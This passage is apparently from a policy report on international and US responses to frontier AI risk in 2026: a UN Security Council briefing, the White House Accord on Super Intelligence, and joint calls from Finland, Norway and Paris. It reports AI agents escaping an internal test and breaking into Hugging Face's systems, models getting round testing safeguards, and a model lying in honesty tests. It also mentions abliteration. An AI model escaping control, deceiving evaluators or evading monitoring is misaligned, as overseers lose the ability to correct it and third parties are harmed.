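Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, had also been expected, but neither briefed the council. On 22 September, *DeepSeek to brief UN Security Council on AI risks this week* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Reuters report based on two sources. The next day, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting* (Zhang, 2026) added Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. The French official's list had included neither company, and *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), a report by China's state news agency, names only Bengio and the three Western executives as invited speakers.

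Nobody has explained publicly why no Chinese developer spoke. The council heard a Chinese diplomat on AI but could not ask a Chinese developer whether its models had also escaped during tests. Google, Meta and SpaceX did not brief the council either, so the industry's case came mainly from the two companies whose accidents had led to the meeting.

### How the states answered

| State | Speaker | Position on international rules |
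|---|---|---|
| France | Jean-Noël Barrot, foreign minister | States should write common rules and set up a global mechanism within the UN |
| Britain | Ed Miliband, foreign secretary | A single set of global standards, pursued through the G20 |
| United States | Michael Kratsios, White House science adviser | No new global governance structure |
| China | Fu Cong, UN ambassador | Cooperation among all countries, without exclusive blocs |
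| Russia | Deputy UN ambassador | Each state decides its own controls; governments may discuss them by consensus |
| Liberia | Lewis G. Brown II, UN ambassador | Act now, without specifying how |

Barrot said that AI capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control them. He also compared AI with atomic energy, which the international community had learned to regulate. The comparison is less encouraging than he perhaps intended, because governments took until 1957, twelve years after Hiroshima, to establish the agency that inspects nuclear sites, and uranium is much easier to count than copies of a program.

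Miliband gave the companies the warmest reception. He said they were "telling us in stark terms that it cannot be left to them", and that governments could not ignore them because they were right, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report. He wanted companies to be more open and governments to prepare for accidents, and argued that people would enjoy the full benefits of AI only once it was regulated. Britain would make control of AI central to its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies.

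Kratsios rejected this approach. He said worries about control of AI were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to constrain it with a new global structure. He added that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the technology's benefits. The Center on International Cooperation quotes another passage, in which he warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". President Trump had told the General Assembly much the same the day before.

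In the quoted remarks, Kratsios opposed any action by an international body to address the risk of people losing control of AI, but he did not deny that the risk exists. His position leaves room for American rules, or for deals between the United States and individual countries, but he offered the council neither. His government has direct legal authority over OpenAI and Anthropic, so his refusal mattered more than any other speech that day.

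Fu Cong said that development and security deserve equal weight and that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and against unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony", plainly meaning the United States. He recommended open-source models, China's preferred way of releasing AI. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarised his position as a call for shared global governance. That is fair, but the remarks reporters quoted were mostly about access to technology and who dominates it, and none were about AI escaping control.

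Russia's deputy ambassador said that keeping people in control of what AI does was the main way to reduce its risks, but that each state should decide on the necessary controls for itself. He said any international dialogue should be inclusive, take place between governments and proceed by consensus. Requiring consensus would allow a single government to hold up an agreement, and limiting the dialogue to governments would leave little room for scientists or companies.

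Brown, the Liberian ambassador, said that "the cost of today's hesitation" must not become "tomorrow's catastrophe". Liberia has no frontier AI developer to regulate and no veto on the Council, so its government can do little about the risk except press those who can act. It would still suffer the consequences of a global disaster.

### What the council can do and what the veto means

Under the UN Charter, the council can declare that a situation threatens international peace and then impose sanctions, order other measures or authorise force. It can also tell states to change their own laws, as it did in 2004, when resolution 1540 required every country to prohibit private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on AI could require states to make developers report serious incidents, or to stop them from releasing models that help people build such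 weapons.

A resolution of this kind needs nine of the 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. The veto does not cover procedural decisions, so the United States could not have vetoed the meeting itself, but it can block any binding result.

A general resolution on frontier AI would almost certainly fail, given the positions the permanent members took in September. The United States rejects new global structures, and Russia wants decisions to remain national. China might support a role for the UN but would be unlikely to accept inspectors in its laboratories if the United States refused them. A narrow resolution has better prospects. Kratsios objected to governance structures, and a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the first item on Amodei's list, would not need one, although a verification system would.

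Even without a veto, a resolution would be hard to enforce. The council's resolutions bind states, which then have to make companies comply. If the United States abstained and a resolution passed, American officials would have to enforce it against American companies, and nobody could easily make them do so.

Press reports of the September meeting mention no vote and no agreed statement. This is normal for a briefing, where members listen to speakers and then deliver their own remarks. Members can also issue non-binding statements in their own names without the consent of other members. Slovenia issued one on AI and international security on 31 December 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Denmark, Greece and France supported it, and France was the only permanent member of the four.

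### The first meeting, in July 2023

The council had first discussed AI formally on 18 July 2023, with James Cleverly, then Britain's foreign secretary, in the chair. The UN Security Council's *Maintien de la paix et de la sécurité internationales* (2023), the official record in French, lists the subject as AI's potential and risks for international peace and security. Reuters' *UN Security Council meets for first time on AI risks* (2023) reports that the United States warned against using AI to censor or repress people, and that China said the technology must not become a "runaway horse".

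Much of the September 2026 meeting resembled the one in 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the 2023 meeting that governments could not leave the development of AI "solely to private-sector actors" and needed robust ways to evaluate it, according to the United Nations' record. Amodei made nearly the same request three years later, with a longer list and more alarming examples. China's complaint had hardly changed either. In 2023 its ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of building "exclusive small clubs" to hold others back, according to the South China Morning Post's *China hits out at ‘a certain country’*.

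The American position had changed a lot. In December 2024 the United States had itself convened the council's second formal meeting on AI, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). South Korea organised another in September 2025. Its agenda, published by the United Nations, included what role the council should play, a question that members still had not settled a year later. The United Nations reported that David Lammy, speaking for Britain at the 2025 debate, saw "resilience" as the only way forward. Miliband's demand in 2026 for global standards was considerably more ambitious.

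The 2026 meeting was the Security Council's first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the possibility that people lose control of them. Earlier meetings on AI had dealt mainly with its use by states, armies and propagandists. Zhang wrote in the Global Times that the 2026 meeting was only the second on AI, but the Council had also held meetings on it in 2024 and 2025.

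### What the week achieved

Barrot, who organised the meeting and has an interest in its success, considers it the first step in an international effort to regulate AI that will take time but is "irreversible". The council has returned to many subjects for decades without resolving them, and the American refusal does not support his claim that the effort is irreversible.

Joris de Mooij, who reviewed the week for New York University's Center on International Cooperation, was more measured. He saw AI governance advancing through coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow arrangement between the United States and China on AI incidents, and the UN's new processes for all countries, where the other efforts might eventually meet. The coalitions can agree on strong language because the most reluctant governments are not in them. The US-China arrangement covers the two countries that matter most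 but only a small part of what Bengio asked for. On this reading, the most practical progress of the week happened outside the council, although the council gave the subject more prominence than any coalition could have.

Britain's plan to use the G20 faces much the same difficulty as a council resolution. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (December 2026) supports the plan but warns that Britain needs the support of the United States and China. The G20 has no formal veto, but it works by consensus, so either government can block an agreement by refusing to join.

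Guterres returned to the subject at the Security Council on 24 November, in a debate on technology and the resolution of conflicts. He asked for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods to evaluate and verify its risks, and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He said people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments hold their makers to account, a comparison Bengio had used in September. He also warned that connecting AI to the command of nuclear weapons would be "a recipe for catastrophe". He pointed to the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance as the places to build cooperation. All states can take part in the dialogue and none has a veto, but it cannot issue binding orders.

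## The United States government and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 23 September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States wanted no new global structure for AI. Six days later, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a domestic alternative, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises to monitor its most capable models, have outsiders check the monitoring and report the results to its board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

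### How the accord came about

In Paris in February 2025, Vice-President Vance said he was not there to talk about AI safety, but by the summer of 2026 the administration was talking about it regularly. In early June, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security, according to *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who had led attempts to stop states from regulating AI, responded that Congress should now deal with catastrophic risk, as long as this did not help China.

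In early August, after the break-in at Hugging Face, officials met the largest developers and announced a voluntary framework for evaluating models. The White House then kept the framework private. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy. This was reasonable, because they could not prepare for rules they had not read.

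The large developers had hoped for something stronger. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that they wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time. In September, several of their leaders publicly called for a slower pace.

*Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reports that more than a dozen technology executives met Trump at the White House on 29 September. Six of them signed the accord: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Elon Musk for xAI (part of SpaceX) and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Sam Altman was giving the main speech at OpenAI's developer conference that day. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

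### The four layers

The accord, also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", fits on one page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. The companies promise "four layers of controls and audits".

The first layer is internal controls, under which companies will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and after deployment. Including training is the best feature of the accord, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and a rule that covered only products on sale would not have applied to that break-in. But the accord sets no threshold for how dangerous a model must be before the company has to act, and it never requires a company to stop training or withhold a release.

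Under the second layer, an internal team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and that somebody fixes any problems. Such a team might have helped OpenAI in June, when a monitoring tool raised an alarm and on-call staff let the test continue, but only if it had been watching at the time. A review three months later would only have recorded the mistake.

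The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who also assesses whether the controls are operating as intended. The accord sets no standard of its own, so the auditor judges the controls against the company's intentions and could truthfully report that a weak control works as intended. For example, xAI's 2025 framework accepted a model that lied in just under half of the cases in a test of honesty, so such a model would have passed an audit against that rule. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and do not have to publish the findings.

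Finally, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find. How much the committee adds depends on who controls the company. Zuckerberg and Musk each hold a majority of the votes at their companies, so they could replace directors who defied them.

The accord's arrangement resembles the way American companies check their accounts. Under a law passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, managers of large listed companies test their financial controls, an outside auditor gives an opinion on them, and a committee of independent directors oversees both. That system works tolerably well, but unlike the accord, it has published accounting standards, a public body that inspects the auditors, and possible prison sentences for executives who knowingly certify false accounts. Standards for auditing AI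 safety are at an early stage. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, mentions one that a start-up called AIUC released in 2025 with advice from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large firms.

Deutscher also points out that the six companies already followed several of these practices. OpenAI had monitoring, an internal safety group and a board committee before its agents got out in July, so its main addition is the regular outside auditor. That auditor will need staff who are willing to talk, but ten days after Brockman signed, OpenAI announced the disputed dismissal of its three safety researchers.

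### Dangers the accord names and omits

The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and asks companies to keep their models from breaking into computer systems or using them in unintended ways. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects that request to incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed. The request covers a narrow form of loss of control. The accord also uses the word "alignment", which could cover much more, but does not define it.

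The accord does not mention extinction, existential risk, catastrophe, recursive self-improvement, models that resist shutdown, or concentration of power. Concentration of power would have been an awkward subject for six of the most powerful companies in the world. The accord introduces its list of dangers with "areas like", so a company could add others.

Anthropic's draft prospectus for selling shares to the public, from the same week, was franker than the accord. It warned investors that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Lawyers list even remote risks in a prospectus to protect the company from later complaints, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely Anthropic thinks disaster is. But a company can be liable for omitting a serious risk from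 a prospectus, a penalty that does not apply to an accord.

The accord also does not address the pace of development, which the executives had been raising all month, and none of its four layers slows that pace. Companies do not have to report incidents to the government or let it test their models, although some do both under other arrangements. The companies do agree to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and these meetings could produce more demanding ones. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president.

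### The deadlines of December 2026 and January 2027

The September text contained no dates. In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to handle AI policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to advise on how the government should handle AI. If the period runs from that date, it ends in mid-February 2027. The task force has asked the president's council of science advisers to evaluate the risks in cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, in biosecurity, and in "model control and accountability" (Gold 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*).

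On 3 December the task force met the six companies and agreed dates with them. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say publicly how and when it will introduce technical controls |
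| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The companies have to hire auditors a month before they have to decide what the auditors will check, which is a little odd. An auditor hired early could help write better standards, but would then be judging their own advice. The promise about the board meeting is weaker than the others, since the White House statement says each company "will aim to" hold it, in wording that The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes from Reuters. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

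The accord sets no penalty for companies that miss a deadline, although Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, spoke of "consequences" for companies that fall short. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which first reported the dates, as calling the accord "nonbinding".

The government could still put pressure on a company by other means. In June it had ordered Anthropic to suspend two models on national security grounds. The Federal Trade Commission can also sue companies whose public promises deceive consumers. These powers predate the accord, and officials decide when to use them. A company the president likes could probably miss a date without trouble, but one he dislikes might not, and Trump's relations with Anthropic have been poor.

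### Biden's voluntary commitments of 2023

The accord has a close precedent. In July 2023 President Biden announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Others, including Nvidia, joined later. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their models before release, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect their models from theft and publish reports on what the models could and could not do. They also promised to develop ways to mark AI-generated content and to study bias and privacy.

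The 2023 commitments offered outsiders more, since they included publishing and sharing information. Trump's accord is clearer about who inside each company is responsible, and it explicitly covers training. It now also has dates, which Biden's commitments lacked. A later executive order by Biden required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, so the accord partly fills a gap he created.

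Companies had been making voluntary promises for about three years when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Those promises may have prevented other accidents, but the break-in makes it hard to argue that another set will be enough.

### What "Super Intelligence" now means

On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", in official letters, reports and websites. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) announced the change. According to the order, AI's growing capabilities represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Trump had earlier objected that "artificial" made the technology sound "fake".

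*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that the order makes the new name the government's preferred term. The law firm Arnold & Porter pointed out in November that the order does not change the legal definition of AI. Trump has asked Congress to write the new name into statute.

The order is at worst a nuisance for most agencies, but it gives a second meaning to a word that the debate on existential risk needs. Researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far beyond human ability, which many of them fear. Under the order, "Super Intelligence" also includes a program that sorts tax forms. Only the space and the capital letters distinguish the two terms, so listeners cannot tell them apart. If a senator says on television that the government has made super intelligence safe, viewers will not know whether the senator means a chatbot on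 a federal website or a system that could outwit humanity.

The campaign for a prohibition has the most to lose from the official usage. When the Future of Life Institute asked for a ban on superintelligence in 2025, it meant AI that does not exist yet. To someone who has picked up the official usage, the same words sound like a demand to ban everything from translation software to cancer screening. Pollsters who ask about superintelligence and anyone who drafts a bill on it will have to define the term even more carefully than before. I have seen no evidence that Trump intended these effects, and his own explanation sounds like ordinary salesmanship.

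The order's harm depends on whether people adopt the term. Musk and Zuckerberg have started to use it, but TechSpot says the public is extremely unlikely to follow. Most journalists have not adopted it. More than two months after the order, Reuters and Semafor were still writing about Trump's "AI task force".

### The administration's case

The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance defended this approach on the day of the signing. Officials mainly cite competition with China, the benefits of AI, and speed.

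The argument from competition is that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, an authoritarian rival will have the most powerful AI. This is a serious argument, and many people who worry about concentration of power accept part of it. It is strongest against a long pause that applies only to the United States, and much weaker against audits and incident reports, which take some money and staff but need not make a company lose its lead. Being ahead also does not help a developer in any country if it loses control of its model.

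Trump has shown little interest in asking China to slow down too, which is the obvious response if the danger is that China will not. On 22 September, a week before the signing, he rejected global governance of AI in his speech to the UN General Assembly. Soon after the signing he also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But in September 2025 he had told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with the help of an AI verification system. He objects chiefly to rules that other countries would help to write or supervise.

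The speech and the accord are therefore consistent. In both, Trump leaves decisions about the most capable models to the United States, and in the accord he leaves most of those decisions to the companies. Other governments have no part in the accord, although their citizens use the same models, and computers in other countries, including Australia, have been among the targets.

Trump argues that AI will eclipse the Industrial Revolution and that the government must not "stifle" it. If AI speeds up medical research, a one-year delay could lead to many deaths. But nobody has shown that audits would cause such a delay, and a bad accident could cause a longer one. Nuclear power in the United States stalled for decades partly because the public stopped trusting it after Three Mile Island. Huang made a similar point at the White House when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned."

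The administration has a better case on speed than its critics usually admit. AI changes within months, while Congress often takes years to pass a law, which is then difficult to amend. The accord took effect immediately, and the companies can update their standards whenever they meet. MeriTalk reports that Kratsios had argued for sector-by-sector regulation at the New Delhi summit in February, so that officials who already know medicine or finance would handle AI in those fields. That is sensible for an AI that reads X-rays, but it leaves a gap for a general-purpose model that escapes from a test, because such a model does not belong to any one sector.

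### The critics' case

Most criticism of the accord is about enforcement. Newsroom America summarises a Newsweek commentary that called morality a poor way to regulate frontier AI. Trump told reporters that there should be "tremendous self-regulation", but critics objected because, in their view, self-regulation had just failed. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

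Defenders can argue that a voluntary promise is better than none and often comes before a law. The accord says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Legislators could also learn from audits which rules work before making them compulsory. This argument is fair if somebody outside the companies sees the results, but the companies can keep the audits private, so Congress may learn very little from them.

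I think a more important weakness is that the accord does not solve the problem the companies brought to Washington. Each says it would slow down if it could be sure the others would too. For that, they need an inspector who has access to all of them and whom they all trust. Under the accord, six auditors may report to six boards, and no company can know what another's auditor found. The government could have been that inspector. In June, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* argued that the federal government has classified intelligence, secure computing and weapons expertise that no private company can match, but the accord OpenAI then signed uses none of them.

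### The fight over state laws

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so several states have written their own. The White House, much of the industry and some Republicans in Congress want a federal law that would override, or "preempt", the state laws.

Its supporters say companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules for the same model, and that small companies would suffer most because they have the fewest lawyers. They also regard the most serious dangers, such as biological weapons, as matters of national security that belong to the federal government. Opponents complain that Congress keeps trying to remove the state rules before it has agreed on anything to replace them, though they do not necessarily object to a national standard.

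In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a moratorium that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025) describes how Republicans tried in November to add an override of state AI laws to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. That attempt also failed. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the administration still needed judges or Congress to agree with it.

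On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress four pages of legislative recommendations. The blogger treeofwoe (2026) explains in *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* that it went to Congress because the next president can erase an executive order. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. The same week, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", which Khan explains would write recent and pending state laws into federal law. The compromise is reasonable on paper, since companies would get one set of rules and the public would keep the protections. The difficulty is deciding which state laws Congress would copy and whether states could later go further.

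Drafters of these bills often promise to exempt "generally applicable" laws, such as those against fraud, which treat AI like anything else. But it is hard to define which laws qualify. If a state required an audit of any company whose software might kill people, lawyers could argue for years about whether that was a law on AI.

The accord does not override any state law, but a company that has hired an auditor and set up a board committee could use it to argue to Congress that state rules are no longer needed. Opponents could answer that the accord, unlike the state rules, carries no penalties. New York's law on frontier developers takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the companies' first deadline under the accord, so they will be subject to both for a while.

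### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and investors also spent heavily on the November 2026 midterm elections, which decided who would write any federal law. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with a candidate.

The largest committee, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and said it had raised $125 million by the end of the year. It supports a single, light national standard and opposes most state regulation. Its main backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Brockman later signed the accord for OpenAI, and Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of Trump's AI task force, is a former managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Meta set up its own committees, and the New York Times reported in February 2026 that the company was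 preparing to spend $65 million, mainly on state elections.

On the other side, Anthropic announced in February that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates from both parties who want safeguards on AI. Early in the election year, opponents of strict regulation therefore had several times as much money as its supporters. People connected with at least three of the six signatories were funding opposite sides of the debate over whether the accord's promises should become law.

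The best-known contest was the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One of the candidates, Alex Bores, had sponsored New York's law on frontier AI developers in the state assembly. Leading the Future chose him as its first target in November 2025. Some of its advertisements barely discussed AI regulation and instead attacked his past work for Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts. Public First Action responded with $450,000 of advertising in his favour.

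It is hard to show that AI money decided this race or any other. The Manhattan primary had several well-known candidates, and voters who had seen an advertisement about immigration were not judging AI. The money may have mattered more to politicians outside the race. A legislator in another state considering a similar bill now knows that sponsoring it could bring a multimillion-dollar campaign against them, and may decide to work on something else.

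## Joint calls by other governments in autumn 2026

Other governments had no part in the White House Accord, and in autumn 2026 several of them tried to gain a say. Finland and Norway published a joint call on 21 September, and France brought governments and companies together behind a second text on 9 November. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for 2027. All three start from the idea that people must stay in control of AI, and their sponsors want developers to report serious incidents and outside experts to test the most capable models. Neither the United States nor China signed either text, and the compact is still a proposal.

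### The call from Finland and Norway

Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, gave his reasons a few days before the call came out. He argued that the government would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made. Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reports that he was already in close contact with colleagues abroad, a week after Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had warned about the speed of development. The comparison with arms companies is a good one, but the companies he had in mind are American, so Norway cannot stop them as it could a Norwegian arms maker.

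He and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, therefore looked for allies. Their text, published in the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), fits on a page. The leaders write that capable AI systems have recently got round testing safeguards and gained "unauthorized access to real-world systems", a clear reference to the summer's incidents. They make three demands:

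1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before deployment and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
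3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution". It would set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first demand is oddly addressed to companies, which cannot meaningfully make testing mandatory for themselves. A government would have to pass a law, and the leaders do not promise one. Testing before deployment would also have come too late to prevent the July break-in at Hugging Face.

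The third demand is the most ambitious. For such an institution to work, somebody would have to define the thresholds, such as the point at which a model can help an expert create a new pathogen. Somebody would also have to test each new model against them and report the result. The institution would then call the states together. The leaders leave all of this open, as well as what the states would decide when they met.

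OpenAI's recent release of Astra suggests what the institution could add. OpenAI rated the model as Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its own framework, and was selling it by 11 September. If the institution had existed and used OpenAI's threshold, the rating would have brought governments together before the sale. Even without the power to stop the release, they could have asked what the new safeguards were and who had tested them. Unless the institution could test models itself, it would still have depended on OpenAI to report its own result honestly. Agreeing on thresholds also proved hard at the summits after Seoul.

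The leaders describe the danger as "serious risks to safety and security" and do not use the words "existential" or "catastrophic". The President of Finland's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), does repeat the UN secretary-general's warning that uncontrolled AI is an existential risk. In it, Støre says the most advanced models should develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. That implies a slowdown if control falls behind, but the call itself contains no demand about pace. The call's milder wording probably made it easier to collect signatures from leaders as different as those of Kazakhstan, Kenya and Germany.

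Reports of how many signed differ. The official list of 21 September has 22 names. Stubb and his prime minister, Petteri Orpo, both signed for Finland, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, which leaves 20 countries:

- **Europe:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain
- **Asia and the Middle East:** Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
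- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Canada, Kenya and South Africa

A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission. Either another country had joined overnight or the higher figure includes Finland twice. Stanciuc also listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as the most important countries that had not signed by then. The call remains open to new signatures, so the total may have changed since.

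### The Paris Call

On 9 November, Emmanuel Macron, the French president, gathered about 50 leaders, company heads and researchers in Paris and by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which Britain, France and Japan signed. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took part, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary and a member of Trump's AI task force, also took part, but the United States did not sign.

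The signatories name the dangers more precisely than Støre and Stubb did. They want to prevent the misuse of AI for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also list "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Governments at the AI summits had not been so specific since Seoul. Britain refused to sign the 2025 Paris summit declaration partly because the declaration avoided hard questions about national security, an objection that would be hard to make to this text.

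The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full wording, which has three main commitments.

The first is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Developers currently choose many of their own tests and report the results differently, which makes it hard to compare models from different companies. A common format would make comparison easier, even if companies and governments disagreed about what was too sensitive to publish.

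In the second commitment, on responsibility, signatories promise "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, from a model's training to its use, with independent outside evaluation. The promise has force only in countries that have written or recognised standards for frontier models, though it sounds like the toughest sentence in the text. Policy makers also recognise that the law should clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

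The third is to share information and set up early warning systems. Governments and companies would classify incidents the same way and tell each other promptly about serious cyberattacks, failures of control and early signs of serious harm. With a working alert channel, Hugging Face might have learned much sooner whose agents had broken into its systems in July.

Companies were signing the Paris Call too, and in it developers "commit" to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training and internal use, which would cover an accident like the one in July. But the duty extends only to operations "within their control", so it would not help if a model had copied itself to somebody else's computers.

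Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices. A company that gives few outsiders access today could argue that it already complies. Developers only "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, a technique for removing the safeguards from a model that anyone can download. Several signatories, including Hugging Face and Mistral, depend on such open models. Developers also "recognize" that companies need reporting lines that protect their researchers. OpenAI signed this a month after it announced the disputed dismissal of three safety researchers.

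CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call is too weak, Stanciuc reports. The signatories set no common limit on risk, so each company can still decide for itself what is too dangerous. CeSIA's criticism is fair, and on this point the Paris Call is weaker than the promises companies made in Seoul, which were to stop if a model's risks exceeded their own thresholds. In Paris they promised to have a way of shutting a model down but didn't say when they would use it.

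### Who signed in Paris

The official lists differ slightly. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which describes its list as still being updated, names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch list of 10 November adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine.

Both lists include Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. The Canadian list has a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan. It also names four civil society signatories: Yoshua Bengio's LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri, a French institute of international relations. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the French and Dutch versions add verification.

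Google and Meta did not sign, and neither list includes SpaceX, Nvidia or any Chinese developer. Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they do not object to voluntary promises as such. Microsoft signed only in Paris, while Anthropic and OpenAI signed both times.

A separate declaration from the same week in Paris concerns protecting children from untested AI models. According to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026), dozens of countries signed it, including the United Arab Emirates. The UAE had supported the Finnish and Norwegian call but is not on either list for the Paris Call. Child safety is an easier subject to agree on. News reports that mention a "Paris declaration on AI" may refer to either the children's declaration or the Paris Call.

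### Burnham's evidence to Parliament

France's meeting was partly preparation for Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reported that evening that Britain wanted to take international AI standards to the G20.

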